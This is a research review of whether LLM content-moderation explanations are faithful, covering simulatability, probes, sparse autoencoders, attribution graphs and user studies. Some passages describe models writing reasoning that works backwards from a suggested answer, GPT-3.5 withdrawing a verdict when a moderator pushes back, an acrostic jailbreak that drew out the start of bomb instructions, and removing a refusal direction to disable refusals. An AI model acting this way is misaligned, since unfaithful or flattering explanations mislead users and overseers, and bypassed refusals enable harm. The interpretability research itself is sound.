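Developers can use a measure of simulatability as a training reward. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b to write reasoning that helped a second model predict its answers. They chose related questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so the second model couldn't succeed by assuming that gpt-oss-120b agreed with it.

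The training worked well for planted cues, where a score that combines catching a cue's influence with avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points. On ordinary related questions, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The benefit also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. In moderation, such a cue might be a note that the poster was quoting someone else, which should count against finding a violation.

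Training improved faithfulness more than describing the test to the model or raising its reasoning effort did. Telling a forum's model to "explain your real reasons" therefore probably won't help much without training.

### Explanations of toxic comments

None of the seven datasets in the February study involves moderation. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) does study explanations of why comments are toxic, but it measures argument-based consistency, which the current version of the paper treats as distinct from faithfulness. An earlier version called the same property "human-aligned faithfulness".

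They regard an explanation as an argument and ask whether the model stands by it. The model first says whether a comment is toxic and lists its reasons. It then sees those reasons again and answers further questions about them. There are five criteria:

| Criterion | What an ideal explanation would satisfy |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The reasons relate to the comment and don't repeat each other |
| Internal reliance | The model needs no further reasons from the comment |
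| External reliance | The model needs no further outside knowledge |
| Sufficiency | If the comment is toxic, each reason is enough by itself |
| Necessity | If the comment isn't toxic, every reason is needed |

Relevance has two scores, and the other criteria have one each. The scores range from 0 to 1 and depend on both the text the model generates and the probability it assigns to the words.

For the Northside post, the model might list the comparison to rats, the call to exclude people and the phone number as its reasons. The researchers would then show it only the comparison and ask whether that is enough to call the post toxic. A consistent model would say yes and add no other reasons.

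Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five datasets. The models gave relevant reasons with fair confidence, scoring 0.54 to 0.72 for strength of support. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled its list of reasons complete for more than 90% of comments. The 8B Llama model did so for about 40% to 60%, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time.

All the models did poorly when prompted about single reasons. On sufficiency, the 8B Llama model scored between 0.34 and 0.38, and no other model scored above 0.15 on any dataset. Ministral did best on necessity, but only because its answer was nearly always that more reasons were needed, whether or not it had classified the comment as toxic.

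The sufficiency criterion is disputable because a forum may reasonably remove a post for several mild faults that it would tolerate individually, and a model that applied this policy correctly would lose marks. The four models are also fairly small by current standards. More importantly, a model could consistently defend a reason that had no effect on its verdict. The scores measure whether the model's statements agree with one another, but checking whether its verdicts agree with those statements would still require a counterfactual test.

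Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used a less demanding check that doesn't measure faithfulness either. He trained simple classifiers to find words that count for or against a label, then looked for those words in DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its classifications of film reviews, news stories and short descriptions. When the model was wrong, its explanations cited more words that counted against the label. A platform could use this pattern to flag doubtful cases for human review, but it doesn't show which words the model used to classify the text.

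### One criterion at a time

Moderation rules often combine several criteria. A rule on violence might cover violent language, violent intentions and practical instructions. A model could agree with human moderators most of the time without being able to tell the criteria apart, so its explanation might cite any of them.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with a method called DECO, which gives each model one criterion at a time. The appearance criterion covers prominent offensive wording, the intention criterion covers the author's harmful attitudes, and the demonstration criterion covers concrete details that someone could follow. Asking how to kill someone would violate the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because the request contains no instructions.

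The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the texts came from four existing moderation datasets. Those datasets don't have separate labels for each criterion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score every text on six features, such as hostile wording and procedural detail, and used fixed formulas to turn the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

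Zhang and colleagues then looked at pairs of verdicts on the same text. Suppose a model judges three posts under two criteria and gets two right under each. If its mistakes fall on different posts, it gets both verdicts right for only one of the three.

The models did worst at separating intention from demonstration. On Civil Comments, a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right 99% of the time when the criteria called for the same answer, but only 29% when they called for different answers. On ToxicChat, the four models got both right between 6% and 17% of the time when the answers differed. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. The models scored lower than that on ToxicChat because they often gave the same verdict under both criteria. Llama, for instance, flagged a question about how to get away with murder as if it contained instructions. Some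 of the labels must be wrong, but the error rate found in the human check is too low to explain these scores.

DECO tests models' verdicts, not their explanations. It gave models only one short criterion to apply, and they still often confused it with another. Like the experiments that deleted or reversed a rule, this result gives reason to doubt that a model flagged a post because of the rule it cites.

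### Different people, different explanations

Even a model that treats people equally might give better explanations to some than to others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models for such differences. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, but not moderation. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The prompt included the decision, so the model only had to explain it.

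The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, although the median difference was only 13.5. Qwen3 32B had the largest average difference, at 74 words, and sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda reports statistically significant gaps on all eight of his measures, which include tone, hedging and reading difficulty.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. Veldanda measured the difference in length between two people's explanations, ignoring whose was longer, and tested whether the average difference was greater than zero. Two separately written texts nearly always differ a little in length, so the average would be above zero even if names had no systematic effect. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much difference to expect when the group doesn't change.

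Most of the gaps were small after accounting for their direction. Explanations for racial minorities were about 2 words shorter than those for white people, which could easily be chance. The differences by gender and religion were clearer. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men did, and Muslims got fewer distinct reasons than Christians, though the result for religion comes from only eight scenarios.

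He measured faithfulness by asking each model to justify the opposite decision as well and checking how much the text changed, which he acknowledges is only a proxy. If a model explains a rejection and an approval in almost the same words, the explanation clearly reveals little about the decision. But a large change doesn't make an explanation faithful, because a model can write two very different arguments without having used either to reach the decision. In this experiment the models hadn't made the decisions, so their explanations couldn't report their own reasons for them.

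Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, shrank the gap on this proxy by 78% to 95%. Veldanda warns that the explanations may simply have become equally vague. To check whether its explanations are less faithful for some users, a platform could instead calculate the normalised gain separately for posts in different dialects or about different groups.

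### Objections to the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that existing tests don't suit them. It mainly criticises tests that alter the input. It leaves out simulatability, but several of its objections apply to that too.

A model can give different outputs for the same input, so a new verdict may be due to chance and not to the edit. Mayne and colleagues measured this by running two models repeatedly and calculating the gain of an ideal observer who always predicted the model's most common answer to each input. That gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35% for both. Chance therefore accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. That is a good reason to run each test several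 times, but chance does not explain most of the shortfall.

This objection applies more strongly to the toxicity study, because that study assumes that a model's overall argument stays about the same from run to run. Zhang and colleagues reduced the variation by having the models always choose the most likely word, as did Veldanda. Their results may not hold for a platform that uses other settings.

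Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking for an explanation can change the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested three prompt wordings on one model and found similar gains, between 26% and 30%. But the wordings differed only in the role they gave the model, such as physician or cardiologist, and all of them asked for an explanation, so the gains apply only to models that are asked to explain their answers. If the Northside forum normally asks for just a 0 or 1 and requests reasons only when a user appeals, the explained verdict may differ from the original one. The forum could measure how often this happens by running a sample of posts with and without a request for reasons.

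A similar effect may have lowered the toxicity scores, since asking a model whether it needs more reasons could prompt it to supply some. This objection doesn't affect DECO, which needs only verdicts. Veldanda avoided it by fixing the decision in advance, but therefore couldn't test whether an explanation matched the model's own decision.

Their broadest objection is that altering the input is an unreliable way to test a language model. Deleting a comma can change the output. A model may also use background knowledge to keep predicting a sentiment after a tester removes every word that expressed it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that if a verdict stays the same without its supposed cause, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. To check whether the verdict changes with any small edit, a tester can also make trivial ones, such as changing "Ring" to "Phone"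 in the Northside post. If these change the verdict as often as removing the post's comparison does, the comparison has no special importance.

Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial inputs by using real records. This is easier with tables than with posts, because each feature in a table has its own column, and a patient's age can change by ten years while everything else stays the same. In a post, changing "rats" to "rabbits" alters the animal, the strength of the insult and a familiar figure of speech at once. Their test on stereotype questions shows that the method can work on ordinary text, but another model had to write the variations, so those inputs were artificial again.

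Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that models' explanations are unlikely to come from introspection, because models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs. A model's own explanations have a small advantage over borrowed ones, but this is only weak evidence of introspection, because the models may have learned that self-knowledge in training.

### One user and one removal

A platform choosing between two models could reasonably pick the one with the higher gain, provided it measured the gain on its own rules and posts. The figure is much less useful to someone who has received an explanation. A gain of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the explanations are faithful, or that each one is a quarter true.

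In the worked example, the explanations raised the number of correct predictions from 60 to 70. They might have corrected ten mistakes and caused none, or corrected 18 and caused eight. The gain is ten either way, but in the second scenario, eight people would have understood the model's behaviour better without the explanation. The gain also doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful in the 60 cases the observer had already predicted correctly.

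Users can't pick out the misleading explanations by reading them. For example, GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures seemed reasonable until the researchers swapped the men and the women. The model's stated confidence is of some help. When Claude Opus 4.5 stated high confidence, its explanations improved the observers' accuracy by about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for medium confidence. But these figures are also averages, and a misleading explanation can come with high confidence.

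The gain also applies only to the model's verdict, not to the earlier violations that led to the Northside user's suspension. The user would learn more about the removal from replacing "rats" with "rabbits" than from any average, because the replacement tests the user's own post. But it would still show only which changes alter the verdict, not what happens inside the model to produce it.

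## Can the reason be read from inside the model?

Researchers can also examine how a model computes a verdict, rather than rely on what it writes about itself. The simplest methods score the words in the input, while others study the model's activations.

### Scoring the words

An attribution score shows how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. One common kind, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it is a player's share of the team's winnings. Here the players are the words or phrases in a post, and the winnings are the model's score.

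The contribution of a phrase depends on what else is in the post. Suppose the forum's model gives different versions of the Northside post these probabilities of breaking Rule 4:

| Version of the post | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.10 |
| Only "Keep the Northside lot out of the meeting" | 0.30 |
| Only "They breed like rats" | 0.70 |
| Both phrases | 0.80 |

Adding the comparison to rats raises the probability by 0.60 if the other phrase is absent and by 0.50 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The other phrase, the demand to keep people out, has a value of 0.15. The two values add up to 0.70, which is the increase from 0.10 with neither phrase to 0.80 with both.

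With more phrases, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. The full post has 17 words, which make 131,072 combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. An engineer can test the result by checking whether deleting the highest-scoring words changes the verdict more than deleting other words does.

In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to real moderation decisions. They collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, including tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They didn't have Twitter's system, so they trained small language models to predict where each tweet had been censored. The two best, Pythia and Llama 3.2, had F1 scores of about 93 out of 100. GPT-4o, which had no such training,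 was right only about 53% of the time.

The researchers then calculated Shapley values for Pythia's predictions and listed the 20 most influential entities for each country. The lists for Germany and France included the Kavanaugh hearings, a fight over a US Supreme Court nomination in 2018. The Turkish list included the Kacmaz family, and the Indian list included "MSG", which looked like spam but referred to a religious group.

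These values explain how Pythia imitates the decisions, but not why the decisions were made. Pythia could predict that a tweet was censored from a name in the news, even if the tweet was removed because of a court order. Yadav and colleagues conclude that censorship is predictable but "remains largely unexplained".

The forum could avoid this problem by scoring its own model's verdicts. But a high score for "rats" would not show whether the model had recognised a comparison between people and animals or had only reacted to an unpleasant word.

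### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict labels from a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled texts and record its activations at one layer. Na used a probe to gather evidence that a guard model's "harmful" verdict was mostly settled early in its reasoning.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* describes a probe that takes very little compute to build. For each dataset, the researchers used about ten pairs of texts, with one text in each pair that followed the rules and one that broke them. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new text's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

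Accuracy here is the probability that the probe ranks a random violation as worse than a random harmless text, so guessing would score 0.5. With pairs from the dataset it was tested on, the probe scored 0.85 on ToxicChat and 0.90 on OpenAI's moderation data. With pairs from other datasets only, it scored 0.71 on both. Across eleven datasets, this version averaged 0.728, the same as a classifier that only counted words. The probe did much better than the word counter on a set of regulatory cases, but the average gives little reason to think it usually detects anything beyond vocabulary.

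Deleting or swapping the rule did not change the probe's accuracy. A probe the forum trained to detect Rule 4 violations might therefore detect nasty posts in general.

Even an accurate probe shows only that some information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might identify the author's dialect even if the dialect had no effect on the verdict. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove the relevant direction from the activations and see whether the output changes.

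*Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal thoughts, reports that removing a direction associated with refusing requests reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 95% to 12%. Removing a random direction left them at 94%, so the effect didn't come from merely disturbing the model.

Much of the best evidence from interventions concerns refusals like these, in which a chatbot responds to its own user. A moderation model labels someone else's post. Both have to recognise harmful content, so the mechanisms may overlap, but researchers would need to check this for each moderation model.

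### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what its builders looked for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate, smaller network, breaks activations down without anyone specifying what to look for. This helps because single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually.

The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it is trained to reconstruct the original activation from them. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents autoencoders for seven Qwen models. For one of these models, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at a time.

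The team used some of these features to build a toxicity classifier. For each language, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and looked for features that were active much more often on the toxic ones. They kept up to ten, and the classifier flagged a new text if any of them was active on any word. In English, this simple rule had an F1 score above 0.90. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

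Engineers can trace every flag to a feature, layer and token. This explanation is faithful by design, because the classifier has no other way to flag a text. But it explains only the classifier's flags, not the verdict the Qwen model itself would give if a platform prompted it to apply a policy.

The explanation is also hard to understand. If a hypothetical feature 20,417 were active on "rats", the forum would still need to know what the feature represents. Usually a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label describing what those texts have in common.

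A wrong label can be hard to notice. Labellers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this check can't distinguish what a feature represents from something that merely tends to occur with it. A feature labelled "comparing people to animals" might actually respond to talk of pests, and on most hateful posts both labels would predict its activity equally well.

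A correct label doesn't prove that a feature matters to the model's behaviour. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes safety features with labels such as "Broad Spectrum Content Moderation Gate". Intervening on another feature, labelled as a moderator of disinformation and reputational harm, rarely reversed the model's behaviour (a reversal rate of 5.6%). The feature's effect may be small, or neighbouring features may have the same effect.

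Researchers usually intervene by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to strengthen the feature, or subtracting it to weaken the feature. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt in a mixture of English and Chinese. After researchers suppressed a highly active feature for Chinese text, the model answered in English. The forum could similarly suppress a feature for animal comparisons and check whether its model still cited Rule 4.

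*NExT-Guard* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Qwen3Guard, a model built for moderation. It uses their features to flag unsafe text while a chatbot is still writing it, whereas most moderation models check only the complete text. This shows that a moderation model's activations contain usable signs of harm, but the system uses them only for detection and does not explain why Qwen3Guard reached a verdict.

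### Tracing a refusal

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and lead to an output. Anthropic used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million features in place of the original model's neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. They then discarded weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

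In their main example of a refusal, the researchers asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model would advertise either product alone but refused the combination, which produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually began "I apologize", so they traced what led to the word "I".

In the graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. These in turn activated features for harmful requests, which led to refusal features and finally to the word "I". The refusal and features representing the assistant's role held back a separate group of features for warning the user.

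The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model:

| Suppressed features | Response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something like a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | An immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

The first experiment shows that the model's refusal depended on information about the danger. If the model had only written "I refused because the mixture is dangerous", that explanation would have been plausible but unproven.

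Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm from its initial training text, and that later training connects these to general features for harmful requests. If moderation models work similarly, a verdict might depend more on a general signal of harm than on the particular rule. That would fit the finding that guard models kept flagging posts after researchers reversed the rule, but nobody seems to have traced such a verdict to check.

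Attribution graphs can also expose unfaithful reasoning. In one test, the researchers asked the model for a cosine it couldn't calculate directly and told it that a person had already worked out an answer. The model wrote out steps that appeared to lead to that answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the answer. Changing the suggested answer changed the result accordingly. A provider could look for the same pattern when a moderation model seems to choose a verdict first and then find a rule to support it. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, which made the search easier.

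*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much of a model is involved in refusal. It reports that a model normally refused 93.8% of harmful prompts, but only 6.3% after researchers removed its refusal direction. Keeping the normal values on 3,000 of about 261,000 candidate connections, or about 1%, brought refusals back to 95.3%. Disabling those connections instead reduced refusals to 20.3%. The paper doesn't claim that all refusals work through a single direction.

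### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" to account for the difference.

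The graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. They might show that the word "rats" influenced the verdict, but not why the model focused on that word more than on the phone number.

Explaining why something didn't happen is even harder. In another experiment, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began giving instructions before it refused. The graph showed how the model had assembled the letters, but not why the refusal features had failed to respond earlier, because a graph contains only active features. A forum trying to learn why its model had missed a violation would face the same difficulty.

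Testing a graph by intervention helps compensate for these gaps. Šekrst and Geld note that the features belong to the replacement model, but researchers observe the effect of changing them in the original model. If the graph were badly wrong, the predicted effect would often not appear. Their main objection is that each prompt takes a great deal of human effort.

Long answers take more work to explain because each graph explains only one token. To study whole responses, *Risk and Refusal* built graphs for selected words and merged them. If the forum's model returned only a 0 or 1, engineers could trace that digit with one graph. If it wrote several paragraphs of reasoning first, the digit's graph might lead back to words in the reasoning, which would need their own graphs.

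### Turning internal states into text

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The first copy receives a larger reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

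In Anthropic's tests on three Claude models, activations rebuilt from the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions therefore preserved a lot of information, but they covered only one layer of each model.

The method has helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions showed Russian in the model's activations well before its reply and before any obvious clue in the message. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A provider might similarly discover that a moderation model treats a dialect as a sign of hostility.

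The researchers test a description by editing it, turning the original and edited versions back into activations, and steering the model with the difference. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it would normally end with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and steered strongly enough, the model usually switched to "mouse" or "house". However, they say the method succeeds only about half the time.

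The descriptions also sometimes contained false statements, such as references to quotations or people that weren't in the text the model had read. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they confirm with other methods. That is sensible for an audit, but a user who received only one description couldn't do the same.

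Šekrst and Geld make the deeper objection that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for describing it truthfully. Similarly, "the one that looks like a teapot" could identify the right house on a street without correctly describing what the house is for. They accept that the steering experiments show a causal link between the activations and the model's behaviour, but argue that the experiments don't show whether an activation represents a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to produce a certain output.

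In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later tested the tools on questions closer to moderation. They checked whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model, which models often leave out of their written reasoning. They improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. Better reconstruction of an activation therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

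A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned copy of the model that takes a question and activations as input. A moderator could ask it whether the author's dialect had affected a verdict. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers, and the question could suggest what they made up. An oracle asked about dialect might therefore cite dialect whether or not it had affected the verdict.

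### Who can use these methods?

The forum's options depend on whether it has the model's weights:

| Method | Access needed | Work for one post |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | The model's scores for altered posts | Many runs of the model |
| Probe | Activations | Almost none once the model has read the post |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and a trained autoencoder | A small extra computation, then interpreting the features |
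| Attribution graph | Weights and a replacement model | A graph for each token, then expert analysis |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two trained copies of the model | About 500 tokens of text for each activation |

A platform that uses a hosted model normally receives only the output, so it can calculate Shapley values but can't use the other methods. If the provider returns a label without a probability, the platform must run each altered post several times to estimate the probability.

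If the forum runs gpt-oss-safeguard itself, it has the weights and could in principle use every method. But it would need tools made for that model. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope*, for example, fit only particular layers of particular Qwen models. Training new tools can take a lot of computing power. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for one open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Even with a trained autoencoder, describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

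Detailed traces take too many resources to run on every removed post. A provider could still investigate a sample, or a group of similar complaints, to look for a fault that affects many verdicts. The forum could also run a low-compute probe on every post and reserve the more intensive methods for posts where the probe's result differs from the verdict.

Even a complete trace of how the model got from "They breed like rats" to "violates Rule 4" would explain only the verdict. The suspension also depended on the user's two earlier violations, which the forum never gave the model.

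## Do the explanations help users and moderators?

Few moderators or users can test an explanation or look inside the model that wrote it. After reading it, a moderator upholds or reverses the verdict, and a user may appeal, repost or give up. Even an unfaithful explanation can change what they do, so researchers have also measured how explanations affect readers.

### Arguing for either verdict

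In 2023, Wang, Hee and colleagues ran a large early experiment with GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They used 100 tweets that human annotators had already labelled as hateful or normal. For each tweet, they told GPT-3 to write one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it wasn't, without asking it to judge the tweet. One tweet suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about the writer's posts. GPT-3 wrote in one explanation that this played down Nazi ideology, and in the other that it was a harmless suggestion about whom to ban.

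The survey had 2,400 respondents in the United States. Separate groups rated the tweets with no explanation, with one explanation or with both, on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). These are the average ratings for the simplest type of explanation:

| Explanation shown | Normal tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet isn't hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
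| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Readers rated GPT-3's explanations of why hateful tweets were hateful 3.85 out of 5 for fluency and 3.70 for logical soundness. They rated its defenses of hateful tweets only 2.33 for persuasiveness, yet those defenses lowered the tweets' hatefulness ratings by 0.39 points. People may therefore misjudge how much an explanation has influenced them.

Wang and colleagues report that explanations led readers to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged if most of its three raters gave it a different label from the one three other people had given it without an explanation. Some labels would have differed anyway, because the original annotators had disagreed on half the tweets. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations swayed people.

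Showing both explanations left the averages almost unchanged, and the researchers recommend showing both to moderators. But GPT-3's step-by-step arguments for the two sides averaged 173 words combined, and 69 of 300 readers didn't scroll to the end. Those readers may have read only the first argument, which was for "hateful".

*LLM-Mod* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 made its own decisions on 744 posts, using the rules of several Reddit forums, called subreddits. It wrote clear justifications and correctly approved 92.3% of the acceptable posts, but caught only 43.1% of those that broke a rule. In a subreddit where people must defend a view of their own, it approved a post about a friend's view that running is the best exercise, even though the post broke several rules. In its justification, the model praised the writer for explaining their reasoning.

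The researchers also told GPT-3.5 that a joke it had flagged as discriminatory was not, and the model withdrew its judgment. When a moderator challenges a model in this way, it may simply repeat the moderator's opinion.

### Reliance on newer models

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether explanations help people tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time if it explained its answer, less often than if it gave no explanation. With an explanation, they were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

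*The explanation makes sense* (2026) tested GPT-4's explanations on 124 people judging the political leaning of news stories. The explanations made them more confident and more consistent with one another, but also drew them towards GPT-4's answers where those differed from the reference labels. The labels described publishers, not individual stories, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right. Greater consistency is useful to a platform, but moderators who all follow the same model will also share its mistakes.

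A platform may not be able to solve this by having a second model review the first one's reasons. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people and 13,600 from language models for answers to common-sense questions. Arguments for or against an answer changed both sets of ratings, but they changed the models' ratings more.

Explanations can help people judge when a model is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when they also saw an LLM's explanation. The explanations helped them both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. This was probably partly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument.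 A moderator can similarly check whether a post contains the words an explanation quotes, but it's harder to check whether those words are hateful.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to moderation. In it, 450 people living in Germany used a mock social network to report posts that were illegal under German law. They had to choose the legal provision each post broke, such as the one on hate speech or the one on incitement. A third had no help. For another third, an AI assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. For the rest, the assistant gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. Everyone who had an assistant got good advice on one illegal post and deliberately bad advice on another.

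| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision after good advice | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision after bad advice | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time after good advice | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

A single suggestion saved about half a minute when it was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong. The most damaging mistakes were near misses, such as suggesting incitement for a hate speech case. Completely irrelevant suggestions did the least damage, presumably because people noticed they were wrong.

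The group that saw opposing arguments also had no highlighted answer to follow, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the arguments themselves. The arguments didn't noticeably improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports, which were of about the same quality in all three groups. When the bad advice was to apply too broad a provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments for and against chose a severe penalty, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that seeing both sides made people more lenient.

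### Professional moderators

Professional moderators know their platform's rules and judge posts all day, unlike the participants in these experiments. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 moderators who worked for Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third of them without any explanation. For another third, the moderators saw the rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. For the rest, they saw structured explanations, in which coloured labels marked the relevant words. In the Northside post, the labels might mark "the Northside lot" as the target and "breed like rats" as the dehumanising comparison.

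Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. That would add up to about three hours over 8,000 posts. Generic explanations saved no time, and in a survey afterwards 80% of the moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt, while 12% ignored them. Most of the moderators (84%) preferred the structured kind. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 didn't change significantly and three became slower. Those three had all started the experiment with that format, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

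Unlike the readers in the GPT-3 study, the moderators didn't become less accurate when explanations were wrong. The researchers had deliberately included harmless posts and wrong explanations, each 10% of the total. The moderators' training and experience may have protected them, but so may the format, since a coloured label contains no argument that could persuade them.

People wrote the explanations, because the best model available for the task had an F1 score of only about 53%. The study therefore shows what good explanations can do for professionals, but not whether an LLM's explanations are good enough. It also measured speed when a moderator reads every post. On the Northside forum, a moderator reads a post only after an appeal, so getting that one review right matters more than saving a second.

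### What users do after a removal

Users whose posts are removed often don't know why. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of these users, 37% didn't understand why, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

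In a second study that year, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having another post removed. Many of the explanations taught users what a community expected of them. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Explanations may also help people other than the recipient, since *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports that public explanations affect the behaviour of people who see them.

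Researchers in these studies did not randomly assign who got an explanation. Moderators who explain removals may also run friendlier communities, which could account for part of the effect. The practical case for explaining is still strong, because a canned message takes little effort to send. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the second study among people who run forums, one participant argued that a notice should give reasons the user can act on. Another complained that "inappropriate" was too vague.

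In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined almost 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They compared notices from bots, from moderators' personal accounts and from shared "modteam" accounts. They measured self-censorship by how sharply a user's posting fell, with a drop of about 84% as the midpoint of their scale. They defined resistance as an unusually high rate of further removals, and compliance as showing neither self-censorship nor resistance. Users complied most and self-censored least after notices from bots. They self-censored most after notices from modteam accounts.

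Bots may handle different violations from human moderators, which could explain this result even if people prefer to hear from a person. A user who forgot to add a tag, for example, has less reason to leave than one whose joke a moderator called racist. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, so we can't tell from the result how users react to a notice that a language model wrote specially for them.

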